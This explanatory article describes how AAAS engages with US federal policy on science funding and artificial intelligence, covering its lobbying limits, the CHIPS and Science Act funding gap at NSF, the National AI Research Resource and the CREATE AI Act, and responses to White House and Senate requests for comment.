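# AAAS and US Federal Policy on Artificial Intelligence and Science Funding

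## How AAAS speaks to the federal government

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) is a US scientific membership society that publishes *Science* and its sister journals. A group of 87 scientists founded it in Philadelphia in 1848, according to *Using Data to Convey Policy Positions* (2024), a set of AAAS staff slides. Unlike most scientific societies, which serve one discipline, AAAS covers all of them, and it is the largest general scientific society in the world, according to its own *The Future of U.S. Government Science Support and U.S. Scientific Leadership* (2025). Its dealings with the federal government mostly concern how much the government spends on research, which agencies get the money, and on what conditions. These dealings include artificial intelligence because university AI researchers depend on federal grants and federally funded computing, and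 because the White House and Congress ask scientific bodies what AI policy should contain.

In 2024 AAAS put its membership at 120,000 scientists and engineers. A brochure from AAAS (2018) gave the figure as "more than 120,000" in over 91 countries, so the number is probably a rough one. Joining is easy, and a Basic Membership is free. Members elect the association's president, but they do not vote on each letter or comment to the government. When AAAS speaks for "the scientific community", its leaders and staff are making a judgment about what scientists want.

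Sudip Parikh, a structural biologist by training, most often speaks for AAAS to the federal government. He has been its chief executive and executive publisher of the *Science* journals since January 2020, according to *Sudip S. Parikh, PhD*, a biography from Research!America, a medical research advocacy group that he also chairs. He runs and represents the society and oversees the journals' publishing operation, but their editors choose what to publish. Chemistry World (2026) notes that from 2001 to 2009 he advised the Republican leadership of the Senate Appropriations Committee on science. That committee writes the Senate's spending bills, so Parikh has firsthand knowledge of the budget process. AAAS also has an elected president, a separate role held in February 2026 by Theresa Maldonado, a vice president of the University of California system.

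### The Office of Government Relations and the budget analysts

The AAAS Office of Government Relations handles day-to-day contact with Congress and the agencies. An AAAS job description on the American Council of Learned Societies page *Haylie Brooke Swenson* (2020) says the office gives policymakers "timely, objective information" on science and technology and helps scientists and engineers take part in policy. AAAS's work also includes advocacy and lobbying. Knowledgespeak's *AAAS appoints Andrew Black as Chief Operating Officer* lists "government relations and advocacy" together within the Office of Public Affairs, which Black manages, and *American Association for the Advancement of Science*, an entry in LegiStorm's database on Congress, records that AAAS has lobbied the federal government. The 2024 slides describe a wish to go beyond "influencing policy behind the scenes" and shape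 debates in public as well.

The office publishes the Policy Alert, a newsletter for members' private use. Staff compile it from news reports, unpublished documents and personal communications. It is a good guide to what the office was watching in a given week, but an item about a new bill is not evidence that AAAS supports or opposes the bill.

AAAS also employs staff in its R&D (research and development) Budget and Policy Program to track federal research spending. The program's main product is a set of online dashboards. *FY 2026 R&D Appropriations Dashboard* (Zimmermann) compares White House, House and Senate spending proposals for science programs for fiscal year 2026. Alessandra Zimmermann, who manages this work, presented the figures in June 2025 at a briefing run by COGR, an association of research institutions. The slides, *On the Hill and in the Ledger* (Altenburg and Zimmermann,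 2025), show the proposed percentage change for each agency side by side.

These numbers are a large part of what AAAS offers in Washington because other groups build arguments on them. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told *The New York Times*, according to the association, that the AAAS analysis showed the Trump administration's budget "would essentially end" American leadership in science. Smith drew that conclusion from AAAS's percentages, though readers can easily mistake such statements for AAAS's own.

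AAAS also places scientists in Congress and the executive branch through its fellowships. In Neuroscience Quarterly's *Q&A*, Parikh put their number at almost 300 in 2020. Since 2023, the fellows have included a group of AI specialists in congressional offices.

### What a charity may spend on lobbying

AAAS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so ProPublica's *American Association For The Advancement Of Science* lists donations to it as tax deductible. That status comes with two restrictions, and the one on elections is total. *Limitations on Lobbying Activities* (2000), a guide from the law firm Venable, explains that such a charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, so AAAS cannot campaign for a senator, though it can praise a bill the senator wrote.

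A charity may lobby, but by default lobbying must not become a "substantial" part of what it does, a standard that Venable calls vague. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a charity that loses its exemption for lobbying too much may owe a tax of 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly agreed to the spending may owe another 5 percent. A charity can instead choose a fixed spending limit under section 501(h). The limit is calculated on a sliding scale, from 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission down to 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives an overall ceiling of $1 million.

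AAAS is large enough that the $1 million ceiling determines how much it could spend on lobbying under this option. A charity reaches that ceiling once its mission spending passes $17 million, and ProPublica gives AAAS's 2024 expenses as $132 million. If nearly all of that counted as mission spending, the scale would allow about $6.7 million without the ceiling. With it, AAAS could spend less than 1 percent of its budget on lobbying. At most a quarter of the permitted amount, $250,000, could go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. Political Law Briefing (2026), another legal guide, adds that a charity pays a 25 percent tax on any spending over the limit. Charities report their lobbying each year on a schedule to their tax return, and the parts they fill in depend on which test they use.

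For a charity such as AAAS, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. Telling a senator to vote for a particular bill counts as lobbying, but answering a White House question about AI policy generally does not, nor does publishing a table of agency budgets that takes no side on a bill. Much of what AAAS does in Washington therefore does not count toward its lobbying limit.

### Kinds of statement and their weight

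A claim that "AAAS supports" something can rest on very different kinds of evidence. How much a statement commits the organization depends on who approved it and how specific it is.

A statement by the board of directors carries the most weight, because the board governs the association and its statements remain AAAS policy until it replaces them. A letter or written testimony from the chief executive carries almost as much. It is an official act on the public record, though it usually addresses the business of one committee on one day. AAAS has long used both forms. A 2008 AAAS policy page lists a formal statement of the association alongside letters that Alan Leshner, then chief executive, sent to Louisiana's speaker of the house and Oklahoma's governor.

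Endorsing a bill is a narrower commitment. It means AAAS wants Congress to pass that text, or at least prefers it to no bill. AAAS may still dislike some clauses, and it may not support a later version with half the funding.

Joint letters are harder to interpret. "AAAS does almost nothing alone," Parikh told Neuroscience Quarterly in 2021, explaining that the association leads on issues that affect all of science and works with specialist societies on issues closer to their fields. Many signatures show that a request has wide backing, but the wording has to be acceptable to every signer and may be much vaguer than any one of them would have written. AAAS is responsible for the request in a letter it signs, but not necessarily for every supporting argument, and not for what a co-signer says elsewhere. The same caution applies to the reports of task forces that Parikh has chaired, such as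 the Vision for American Science and Technology (VAST) of February 2025.

Formal comments to an agency are also official, but the agency picks the questions, so a comment may leave out a topic simply because the agency didn't ask about it.

Speeches and remarks to reporters commit the organization least. At the 2026 annual meeting, Parikh attacked "really random, haphazard cuts to science", Chemistry World reported. The remark clearly reflected the view of AAAS's leadership, but the wording was his own and it contained no proposal that Congress could adopt.

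In April 2025, Parikh distinguished his own judgment from the association's policy in testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The government partly repays universities for the indirect costs of research, such as buildings and administration, which are officially called "facilities and administrative" (F&A) costs. The administration wanted to cap these payments at 15 percent at some agencies. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Sudip S. Parikh*, Parikh (2025) called this "an arbitrary blanket cap" that would damage institutions in every state. He also wrote that AAAS "does not have a formal position on F&A", and welcomed the idea that researchers should develop simpler and more transparent models.

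The two remarks are compatible. Parikh, the chief executive of AAAS, opposed the cap in official testimony, telling the Senate that it would do great harm. But AAAS had no policy on how the government should pay for overheads instead. It would therefore be wrong to say that AAAS's position is that the overhead system should stay as it is, and Parikh himself declined to call that system "perfect or even good".

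Articles in *Science* need the most care because the journal carries the AAAS name. An editorial or policy article there expresses its authors' views. Many of the authors work at universities and have no role in the association, and the editors can publish two articles that recommend opposite policies. An article's argument would become an AAAS position only if someone entitled to speak for the association adopted it, for instance in testimony or a board statement. This is true even though Parikh is the journal's executive publisher, because he can publish an argument without making it himself. An editorial he signed would be harder to classify, but roughly comparable to his speeches.

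### How federal research money reaches a laboratory

Most of AAAS's requests to Congress concern money, and an apparent success can shrink at several stages of the process. Suppose Congress sets up a program to give university researchers computing time. The amounts below are invented.

| Stage | Who acts | Amount | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Congress | $100 million | Creates the program and states how much Congress may spend on it; provides no money |
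| Budget request | President | $40 million | Proposes a figure, which Congress may accept, change or ignore |
| Appropriation | Congress, in a bill the president signs | $70 million | Provides money for one fiscal year |
| Obligation | The agency | $50 million | Commits the money legally, mostly by awarding grants |

Any of these figures could appear in a headline as the program's funding, but only the last has reached researchers, and the agency pays it out over the life of the grants. An appropriation provides what is technically called "budget authority". *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), from NCSES, the government's center for science statistics, defines this as the main legal authorization to enter into obligations. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) *Federal Science Budget Tracker*, so fiscal year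 2026 began in October 2025.

Congressional appropriations can differ greatly from White House requests. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, by 57 percent. Congress cut it by about 3.5 percent, Chemistry World reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) put the same request at $181.4 billion for all federal research and development, only 6 percent below the year before. That total doesn't show the large cut proposed for NSF, which is a good reason for AAAS to publish its comparisons agency by agency.

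In the example, $20 million has been appropriated but not obligated. The agency may have been slow, or the White House may have told it to hold the money back. When the executive branch withholds funds that Congress has appropriated, it is called impoundment. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and may hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the agency must release the money.

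Delays can also deprive researchers of money without anyone announcing a cut. An agency has a limited time to obligate its money, often one or two years for research, and after that it cannot use what is left for new awards. If review panels do not meet, grants do not go out, and researchers lose access to any money not obligated by the deadline. Advocates' work no longer ends when Congress appropriates the money, which is why Parikh's testimony in April 2025 dealt with the slow pace of obligations as well as the next year's budget.

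### OSTP and requests for information

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy across the agencies. Congress created it in 1976, as Government Affairs Institute's *American Scientific Leadership Depends on Congress* recounts. OSTP does not run a large grant program. It influences policy by shaping the president's plans and how agencies spend their money, so a group that wants to change AI research policy across the government has good reason to write to it.

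The invitation to write is often a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency or a lawmaker asks for written comments before making policy. The notice lists questions and a deadline. Anyone can reply, including companies, universities, societies and private citizens, and the office that asked may use or ignore the comments.

An RFI has far less legal force than a proposed rule, although both invite public comment. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, proposed regulations giving political appointees more control over federal grants. It allowed 45 days for comments and received nearly half a million, according to Ellickson (2026), in *Science Is Under Attack. But Scientists Are Speaking Up*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the rule. AAAS was among the many societies that posted comments,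 guides or blog posts against it. An agency has to respond to significant objections before finalizing such a rule, and a court can strike the rule down if it fails to. Agencies don't have to respond to RFI submissions. To credit AAAS with a policy that followed an RFI, a reader has to find the overlap between the policy and AAAS's submission, then check how many other respondents asked for the same thing.

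## The CHIPS and Science Act and the National AI Research Resource

AAAS wanted the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022, but it did not get most of the research money it hoped would follow. Congress appropriated about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. For the research agencies, it mostly set spending targets, and later Congresses fell far short of them. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data and tools for AI researchers, has also had broad political support but uncertain funding. AAAS's views on NAIRR are much harder to find than its views on the act.

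### Two kinds of money in one law

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs most of the semiconductor program. NIST's *AAAS Business Meeting*, a speech to the association in early 2023, lists $39 billion in incentives for companies that build or expand chip factories, more than $11 billion for semiconductor research and development, and another $2 billion that the Defense Department administers.

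The Act's research sections came with no comparable appropriation. The Science Coalition, a group of research universities, counted nearly $170 billion in authorizations for research agencies over five years. Sheffield (2022), in *CHIPS Act is signed into law*, put the National Science Foundation's share at $81 billion, enough to double its budget by 2027. ASTC's *CHIPS and Science Act Authorizes Significant Investment in STEM*, written for science museums, noted that these were "authorization levels, but not appropriations".

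Congress nearly separated the act's semiconductor funding from its science provisions. The Senate passed a broad competitiveness bill in June 2021 and the House passed its own in February 2022, with more than 1,000 differences between them (Smith, 2022, *The CHIPS and Science Act becomes law*). By that summer, chip companies were deciding where to build, and science groups feared that Congress would rush the semiconductor funding through and drop the science provisions. On July 19, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a test vote on a version with both. It succeeded, and within ten days the Senate had passed the final bill by 64 to 33 and the House by 243 to 187.

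### What AAAS asked for

AAAS made its most specific requests in a joint letter to congressional leaders that summer, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress must pass the COMPETES Act and USICA to strengthen American science*. The 35 signers wanted a final agreement by the end of July, with the $52 billion for semiconductors kept in the same bill as the science provisions. They also asked for $10 billion in extra appropriations for NSF, the Department of Energy and NIST, because "neither bill would provide the actual funding needed" to carry out the plans. The letter mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of fields where delay might help rival countries.

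Congress met the deadline and kept the chip money in the bill, but it left out the $10 billion. Before the vote, AAAS had publicly warned that the research half of the law might go unfunded. It had also supported the chip subsidy, arguing that semiconductors depend on continued advances in science and engineering.

Parikh's own remarks were warmer and less specific. Before the bill passed, he called it "a once-in-a-generation opportunity" and urged both chambers to support it. Afterwards, Smith reports, he called it "one of the most important pieces of science and technology legislation in a generation". He also called investments in science "a down payment on our future", the same metaphor the joint letter had used for the missing $10 billion. An advocate has good reason to praise a new law because he will soon ask the same legislators to fund it, so Parikh's praise isn't evidence that he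 was satisfied with the money.

House Science Committee Democrats' *Engagement on the CHIPS and Science Act* (2022) lists AAAS among the groups that engaged on the bill. The listing is weak evidence of anything, because the list also includes Ford, the United Auto Workers and the White House budget office, and it doesn't give any group's position.

### The argument over chip subsidies

Opponents asked why taxpayers should pay profitable companies to build factories. Supporters cited national security and other governments' support for their own chip industries. The United States used about 30 percent of the world's chips but made about 12 percent, according to NIST. It had no capacity to make the most advanced ones, and China had already put $150 billion into its own industry. NIST also argued that innovation had moved abroad after manufacturing did, because engineers improve chips by making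 millions of them.

These reasons for wanting domestic factories don't show how many the companies would have built without help. The joint letter cited Intel's decision to delay breaking ground on an Ohio plant as proof that Congress had to hurry, but a company negotiating for a subsidy would likely delay whether or not it needed the money.

Another dispute concerned the conditions attached to the grants. For instance, a company seeking more than $150 million had to provide affordable child care for its workers. In *We Owe It to Taxpayers to Get Domestic CHIPS Manufacturing Right*, Senator Cruz, a Texas Republican, called such rules "back-door progressive social policy" that would raise costs and leave chipmakers reliant on subsidies. He also worried that environmental reviews would slow construction, and he led a bipartisan amendment to exempt most of the subsidized projects from them.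 NIST argued that the factories needed workers whom the industry had not traditionally hired, and that child care would help recruit them. It also said it would favor projects that attracted the most private capital. AAAS took no visible part in the dispute, and hosting NIST's speech did not commit it to NIST's position.

### The gap at the National Science Foundation

NSF's budget is a fair measure of how much the Act's research provisions helped university AI researchers. The table compares the funding the Act authorized for NSF with the amounts Congress appropriated in its annual spending laws.

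| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Gap | Gap as share of authorized level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.90 billion | $9.87 billion | $2.03 billion | 17% |
| 2024 | $15.65 billion | $9.06 billion | $6.59 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $16.71 billion | $9.06 billion | $7.65 billion | 46% |

Over the three years, Congress appropriated about $28 billion of the $44 billion it had authorized for NSF, a shortfall of roughly $16 billion, or 37 percent. The authorized level rose every year, while the appropriation fell and then stayed flat.

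Even in the first year, 2023, NSF's regular budget did not grow. The agency's entire increase over the year before came from a supplemental appropriation of about $1.0 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. In 2024, under domestic spending caps that Congress and Biden had agreed to the previous summer, NSF's total fell by about 8 percent.

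Like Congress, the White House fell short of the Act's targets, which the president had signed into law. Its 2024 request for the research agencies was $5.1 billion, or 19 percent, below the Act's combined levels, and NSF again had the largest shortfall.

AAAS had warned of this in the joint letter, but its later statements on the gap are surprisingly general. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Sudip Parikh* (2025), delivered to the House Science Committee that February, Parikh said the national commitment to fundamental research "has stalled". He did not mention the CHIPS and Science Act or NSF's shortfall, nor did he mention the Act in his Senate testimony two months later. By then he had more urgent concerns, including a spending freeze and canceled grants.

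"How NSF's budget got Hammered" is a news article in *Science*, not a statement by AAAS. The Association of American Universities (AAU) lists it as an "AAAS Analysis", so its blunt title is easy to attribute to AAAS by mistake.

Computing societies tied their demands to the Act. The Computing Research Association's *Six Leading Computing Organizations Call on Congress to Fully Fund the CHIPS* (2024) argued that a country cannot lead in AI with "cuts or flat funding" at its research agencies. It suggested that Congress could put extra research money into AI legislation. Other advocates asked for less than the Act's target. In a letter that AAU published, the Coalition for National Science Funding noted that the target for NSF in fiscal 2026 was $17.8 billion but asked appropriators for at least $9.9 billion, a little over half.

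### What NAIRR offers researchers

Training and testing large AI models takes more computing power than most universities can buy. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) wrote that access to computing and data was "too often limited to large technology companies and well-resourced universities". A researcher elsewhere may, for example, have a good idea for testing a model's safety but be unable to run the experiment.

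NAIRR is meant to fill that gap. Under the Senate bill to make it permanent, it would offer computing time, access to AI models, curated datasets, training and user support, and testbeds for evaluating AI systems, according to Senator Martin Heinrich's office (*Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*). Researchers, teachers and students at universities and nonprofits could use it.

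Congress took the first step with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which created a task force to design the resource. The task force drew its members equally from government, academia and private organizations and worked for 18 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter for NAIRR Authorization 7 19* (2023). In its final report, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) set out a roadmap for building NAIRR and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year.

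No one has provided money on that scale. Biden ordered a pilot in his 2023 executive order on AI, and NSF launched it in January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act*. Heinrich secured $30 million for NAIRR in a Senate spending bill for fiscal 2025, about 7 percent of the task force's yearly average. The pilot has still been useful, and had made more than 150 awards of computing and other resources by the time Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, testified for it in the House. NYU's *NAIRR ‘Essential’ to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say* quotes her saying that "we simply cannot compete against China" without it.

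The Trump administration kept the pilot going. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a "lean and sustainable" capability for running NAIRR, so that it could reach more researchers and educators. It also recommended working with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models and data, but named no budget. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center for NAIRR, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The center is supposed to help NSF expand access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). NSF was thus setting up what looked like permanent operations for NAIRR, although the program did not yet have a lasting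 basis in law.

### The CREATE AI Act and its donors

The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) would establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in law. Members of both parties first introduced it in 2023. A Senate committee approved it, but it died when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025. They revised the bill to let NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies, and the new version authorized no specific sum.

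The sponsors said this would achieve NAIRR's purpose "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". Partners could contribute existing cloud computing, datasets, storage or AI models. The sponsors had some evidence for this, since companies had contributed resources to the pilot from the start.

CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* warned that if Congress made NAIRR permanent but appropriated no money for it, NSF would have to fund it from its other programs, and donations were unlikely to make up the difference. The association asked, reasonably given NSF's recent budgets, whether it would be prudent to maintain the program on those terms.

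Donations also conflict with part of the case for NAIRR. Obernolte has said he fears that advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". Those companies are the most likely donors, and they can decide what to give and when to stop. Free computing time still helps universities, but NAIRR would offer them less independence from the companies if it relied heavily on donations.

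An older objection was that NAIRR would duplicate existing resources. In a response collected in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), the consulting firm Accenture noted that the national laboratories already offered researchers computing, and it wanted NAIRR to put shared data first. Supporters can reply that the gap the task force described existed despite those facilities, and that the bill covers data and training as well as computing.

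Few legislators have objected openly. Heinrich and three colleagues reintroduced the Senate bill on April 29, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill 29 to 0, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. That appears to be the House bill's most recent formal step as of early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

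CRA had predicted that the bill would need to be part of a larger package to pass. Obernolte has drafted one with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, but it would also override many state AI laws. NAIRR could therefore lose some of the support it has attracted easily.

### AAAS and NAIRR

AAAS does not appear to have taken a public position on NAIRR or the CREATE AI Act. It is not among the 84 respondents to the 2021 request for information, or the 23 in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a separate society, helped write one of the 2021 responses. Heinrich's 2026 list of the Senate bill's supporters includes Indiana University and several technology groups, but not AAAS. Parikh did not mention NAIRR in either of his 2025 testimonies.

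The closest thing to a position on NAIRR is a recommendation in the VAST report, from the task force that Parikh chaired. The report proposed "aggressively" increasing spending on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields, according to Physics Today's *US science leaders offer blueprint for maintaining global leadership in STEM*. A supporter of that proposal would probably welcome NAIRR, but could also prefer to spend the money on ordinary research grants.

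AAAS may have left the matter to the computing societies, in line with Parikh's description of how it divides work with specialist groups. Its unstated position can't be inferred from their views or from Parikh's remarks on other subjects. He told the House in February 2025 that private research funds "complement but do not replace federal investment", but he was talking about research spending as a whole, not the CREATE AI Act's donation clause, and he spoke eight weeks before the sponsors introduced that version of the bill.

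## Answers to government requests for comment on AI and science

Between May 2023 and November 2025, the White House and a pair of senators made six broad requests for public comment on AI or on speeding up science. University associations, computing societies and the National Academies each answered at least one. No AAAS response to any of the six has been found. AAAS may still have responded, because the senators keep their responses private and OSTP had not published the responses to its last request as of January 2026. The main sources for AAAS's views on AI policy are therefore a task force report, a three-sentence statement praising the senators' project, and a 2024 conference.

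### Three requests on AI strategy

In May 2023, the Biden administration asked for help with a national strategy to gain the benefits of AI and limit the risks (OSTP, *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). *The CCC Responds to OSTP's Request for Information on National Priorities* (Hunter, 2023) describes how the Computing Community Consortium, a computing research group, focused its response on the role of academic research. No AAAS filing has been found.

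The Trump administration started over. An executive order of January 23, 2025 called for an AI Action Plan, and two weeks later OSTP asked the public what should go into it. OSTP wanted policies that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare private companies unnecessary burdens. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 responses. (NITRD is the federal program that coordinates computing research.)

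One respondent, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), is easy to confuse with AAAS. AAAI is a society of AI researchers and practitioners with over 8,000 members, according to its *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025). Its filing is not evidence of AAAS's views.

Several universities and societies also answered. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) and two other Stanford centers made four recommendations, including open innovation and evidence-based AI policy. Hourihan (2025), writing for the university association AAU, said in *Comments in response to 90 FR 9088* that AI tools could "fundamentally transform scientific research".

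No AAAS response to this request has turned up either. *FASEB Responds to Request for Feedback on AI Action Plan* (Zeitzer, 2025) reports that FASEB, a federation of biology societies, also responded, though it doesn't specialize in AI. This weakens one possible explanation for AAAS's absence, that it often leaves specialist subjects to specialist societies.

In April 2025 OSTP asked how to rewrite the government's AI research and development strategic plan, which would guide federal AI research for the next three to five years. The request was closer to AAAS's usual business because it concerned what research the government should support. OSTP (2025) listed possible topics, including infrastructure for AI researchers and research that would support American workers. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* holds only 333 responses, although officials also considered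 the responses they already had for the Action Plan. Again, no AAAS filing has turned up. Parikh testified to Congress in February and April that year, mostly about research funding, so AAAS may have had other priorities.

### The VAST report

The VAST report is the fullest statement of the program that Parikh promotes. It came out on February 25, 2025, while OSTP was still taking comments on the Action Plan. It is not an AAAS filing and does not commit AAAS to every one of its recommendations.

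However, AAAS's leaders were closely involved. Parikh chaired the task force, and Andrew Black, then AAAS's chief of staff, was its executive director, according to Knowledgespeak's *Task Force releases Vision for American Science and Technology*. Parikh is also one of four chairs of the Science and Technology Action Committee, which released the report, according to *Broad Coalition Releases Vision for American Science and Technology (VAST)* (2025), an announcement from AERA, an association of education researchers.

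Work on VAST began in August 2024, before the presidential election. That October, the task force planned to take a draft to the transition teams of the next administration and Congress, according to Axios's *Scientists to pitch Washington on revitalizing sector* (2024). Federal science agencies were laying off staff by the time the final report appeared. Parikh said the task force had debated "how to react to the current moment" and chose to offer a long-term vision, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics's science policy news service.

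The proposals fall into three groups:

- **Removing barriers.** The task force wanted changes to the tax code, especially the research tax credit, to encourage companies to do more research.
- **Workforce.** It proposed a modern version of the National Defense Education Act of 1958, with an emphasis on school science, and green cards for scientists and engineers in certain fields. It also wanted to reform and expand the H-1B visa program for skilled workers.
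- **Targeted research investment.** It called for more spending on AI, materials science, quantum computing, biotechnology and energy.

The task force named AI as one of five priorities but did not treat the list as permanent. It proposed a "recurring national priority-setting process" to confirm which research fields matter most to competitiveness and security, so AI's place on the list would be reviewed regularly. The main argument for spending more was competition with China. Neither FYI nor Axios' *Science and tech leaders unveil US action plan* (2025) reports any recommendation on AI safety or regulation.

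At the launch, Parikh made an economic case for federal research. He said the government invests about $200 billion a year in science and technology, which makes possible almost $800 billion a year from industry and philanthropy. He argued that more federal funding would bring in more private funding.

Parikh's figures show that private spending is about four times federal spending, but not how much of the private spending depends on federal spending. The argument is harder to make for AI than for most fields, because large companies already have strong commercial reasons to invest in it. Parikh could reply that companies neglect basic questions with no obvious product, and that their current products build on decades of public research.

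Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, raised a different objection at the same event. He wanted the United States to stay first in science, but said that interest on the national debt was taking up so much tax money that "we've got to be very careful about where we put our money".

Other groups took up VAST after its release. ASME's *A New Vision for American Science and Technology*, for example, recommended it to mechanical engineers and highlighted its proposals for faster testing and certification of new technologies.

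### Science ten times faster by 2030

Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, announced the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) on March 14, 2025, according to RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025). They want to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In May they asked the public for ideas on data, computing, AI, collaboration and "processes", including regulation, and said the answers would guide legislation (Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements*).

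In Senator Martin Heinrich's *What Leaders Are Saying About the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, Parikh wrote that AAAS "applauds" the senators' commitment to science and "the goals they have laid out". He wrote that policymakers need a roadmap to keep the country ahead, and that AAAS "stands ready to work with" the senators and the rest of Congress. Because he was speaking for AAAS by name, his statement commits the association more than VAST does.

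Parikh's endorsement is rather cautious. He praised the project's goals, which include the tenfold target, but he didn't mention the target, AI, computing or data, and he asked for no particular policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)* lists the American Chemical Society and AAU as endorsing organizations, but not AAAS. This may be an oversight, or the senators' staff may have read the statement as friendly but not an endorsement.

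The Computing Research Association (CRA) was more direct, issuing its own endorsement, *CRA Endorses the American Science Acceleration Project* (2025). Nancy Amato, who chaired CRA's board, said in the statement on Heinrich's page that investing in scientific infrastructure was "a must" if the country was serious about AI, quantum computing and "fulfilling the promises made in the Chips & Science Act". AAU sent Congress eight recommendations, including better planning and larger, more sustained investments in AI research and infrastructure, according to Hourihan's *Eight Ways Congress Can Help U.S. Researchers Drive AI-Powered Scientific Breakthroughs*.

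CRA, AAU and AAAS all wanted Congress to help American science stay ahead. CRA and AAU told Congress what to fund, while AAAS spoke for "the U.S. science and technology enterprise" as a whole. This general wording gave the senators little to put in a bill, but it suits a society that includes ecologists and chemists as well as computer scientists, since its members may not agree that computing should come first.

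#### What would be ten times faster?

In their *ASAP Request for Information*, Senators Heinrich and Rounds asked which measures of the speed of innovation already existed and which still needed to be created. Their one example of a measurable goal was cutting the time to bring a new drug to market from ten years to one.

AI could make some steps of that process much faster without getting close to the goal. Heinrich's office cited 10- to 50-fold improvements from AI methods in areas such as drug design and materials screening. Suppose that design takes two of a drug's ten years. If AI makes it 50 times faster, design takes about two weeks, but the drug still needs a little over eight years to reach patients, because a better design tool does not by itself shorten other work such as clinical trials. The senators also asked about regulation, funding and supply chains, so they evidently knew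 that AI alone would not be enough. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), from a group of researchers at Princeton University, also says that the project should measure progress and identify bottlenecks.

In *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, Alondra Nelson (2025) of the Institute for Advanced Study welcomed a bipartisan science initiative at a time of federal cuts, but argued that acceleration alone would worsen existing weaknesses in American research. She wrote that computing already favors established researchers at elite institutions and that poorer institutions may not be able to prepare their data for AI, so more speed could widen the gap between them.

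Nelson also worried that AI might steer researchers toward small advances if they all use similar models trained on past papers. Her example was Barbara McClintock's work on DNA that moves within the genome, which other scientists at first rejected because it contradicted their assumptions. A model trained on the literature of the time would have learned the same assumptions. Nelson wanted wider participation in research, public benefit from publicly funded results, and strong safety standards. She credited such standards for the success of American drug companies.

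The senators already raised some of these concerns when they asked how to protect privacy while sharing data, what a "democratic AI research ecosystem" should look like, and how to bring products to market faster without losing safety or public trust. However, their questions do not ensure that a law would address these concerns, and the main target is still defined only by speed.

Nelson's article was an editorial in *Science*, so AAAS's journal published a critique of a project whose goals AAAS's chief executive, Parikh, had praised. But Nelson did not mention Parikh's statement, and Parikh said nothing against wider access.

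The first bill to use the responses, the Homestake AI Act, was far narrower than the project. It would set up a Department of Energy pilot program to collect organisms from extreme or threatened environments and sequence their genomes, giving AI researchers more data for finding treatments. Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases* quotes supporters from OpenAI, Microsoft and several South Dakota universities, but no one from AAAS.

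### The requests of late 2025

In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" the development, deployment and adoption of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) called on OSTP to withdraw the request and focus on protecting people from harm, arguing that asking only about obstacles to AI ignored the damage AI already does. No response from AAAS has turned up, though one could have shown which rules the association wanted to keep.

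OSTP's November request was about science in general. *Notice of Request for Information; Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (OSTP, 2025) set a deadline of December 26 and included thirteen prompts on subjects including private partnerships, regulation, research security and the use of AI in research. *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that OSTP received more than 12,000 comments.

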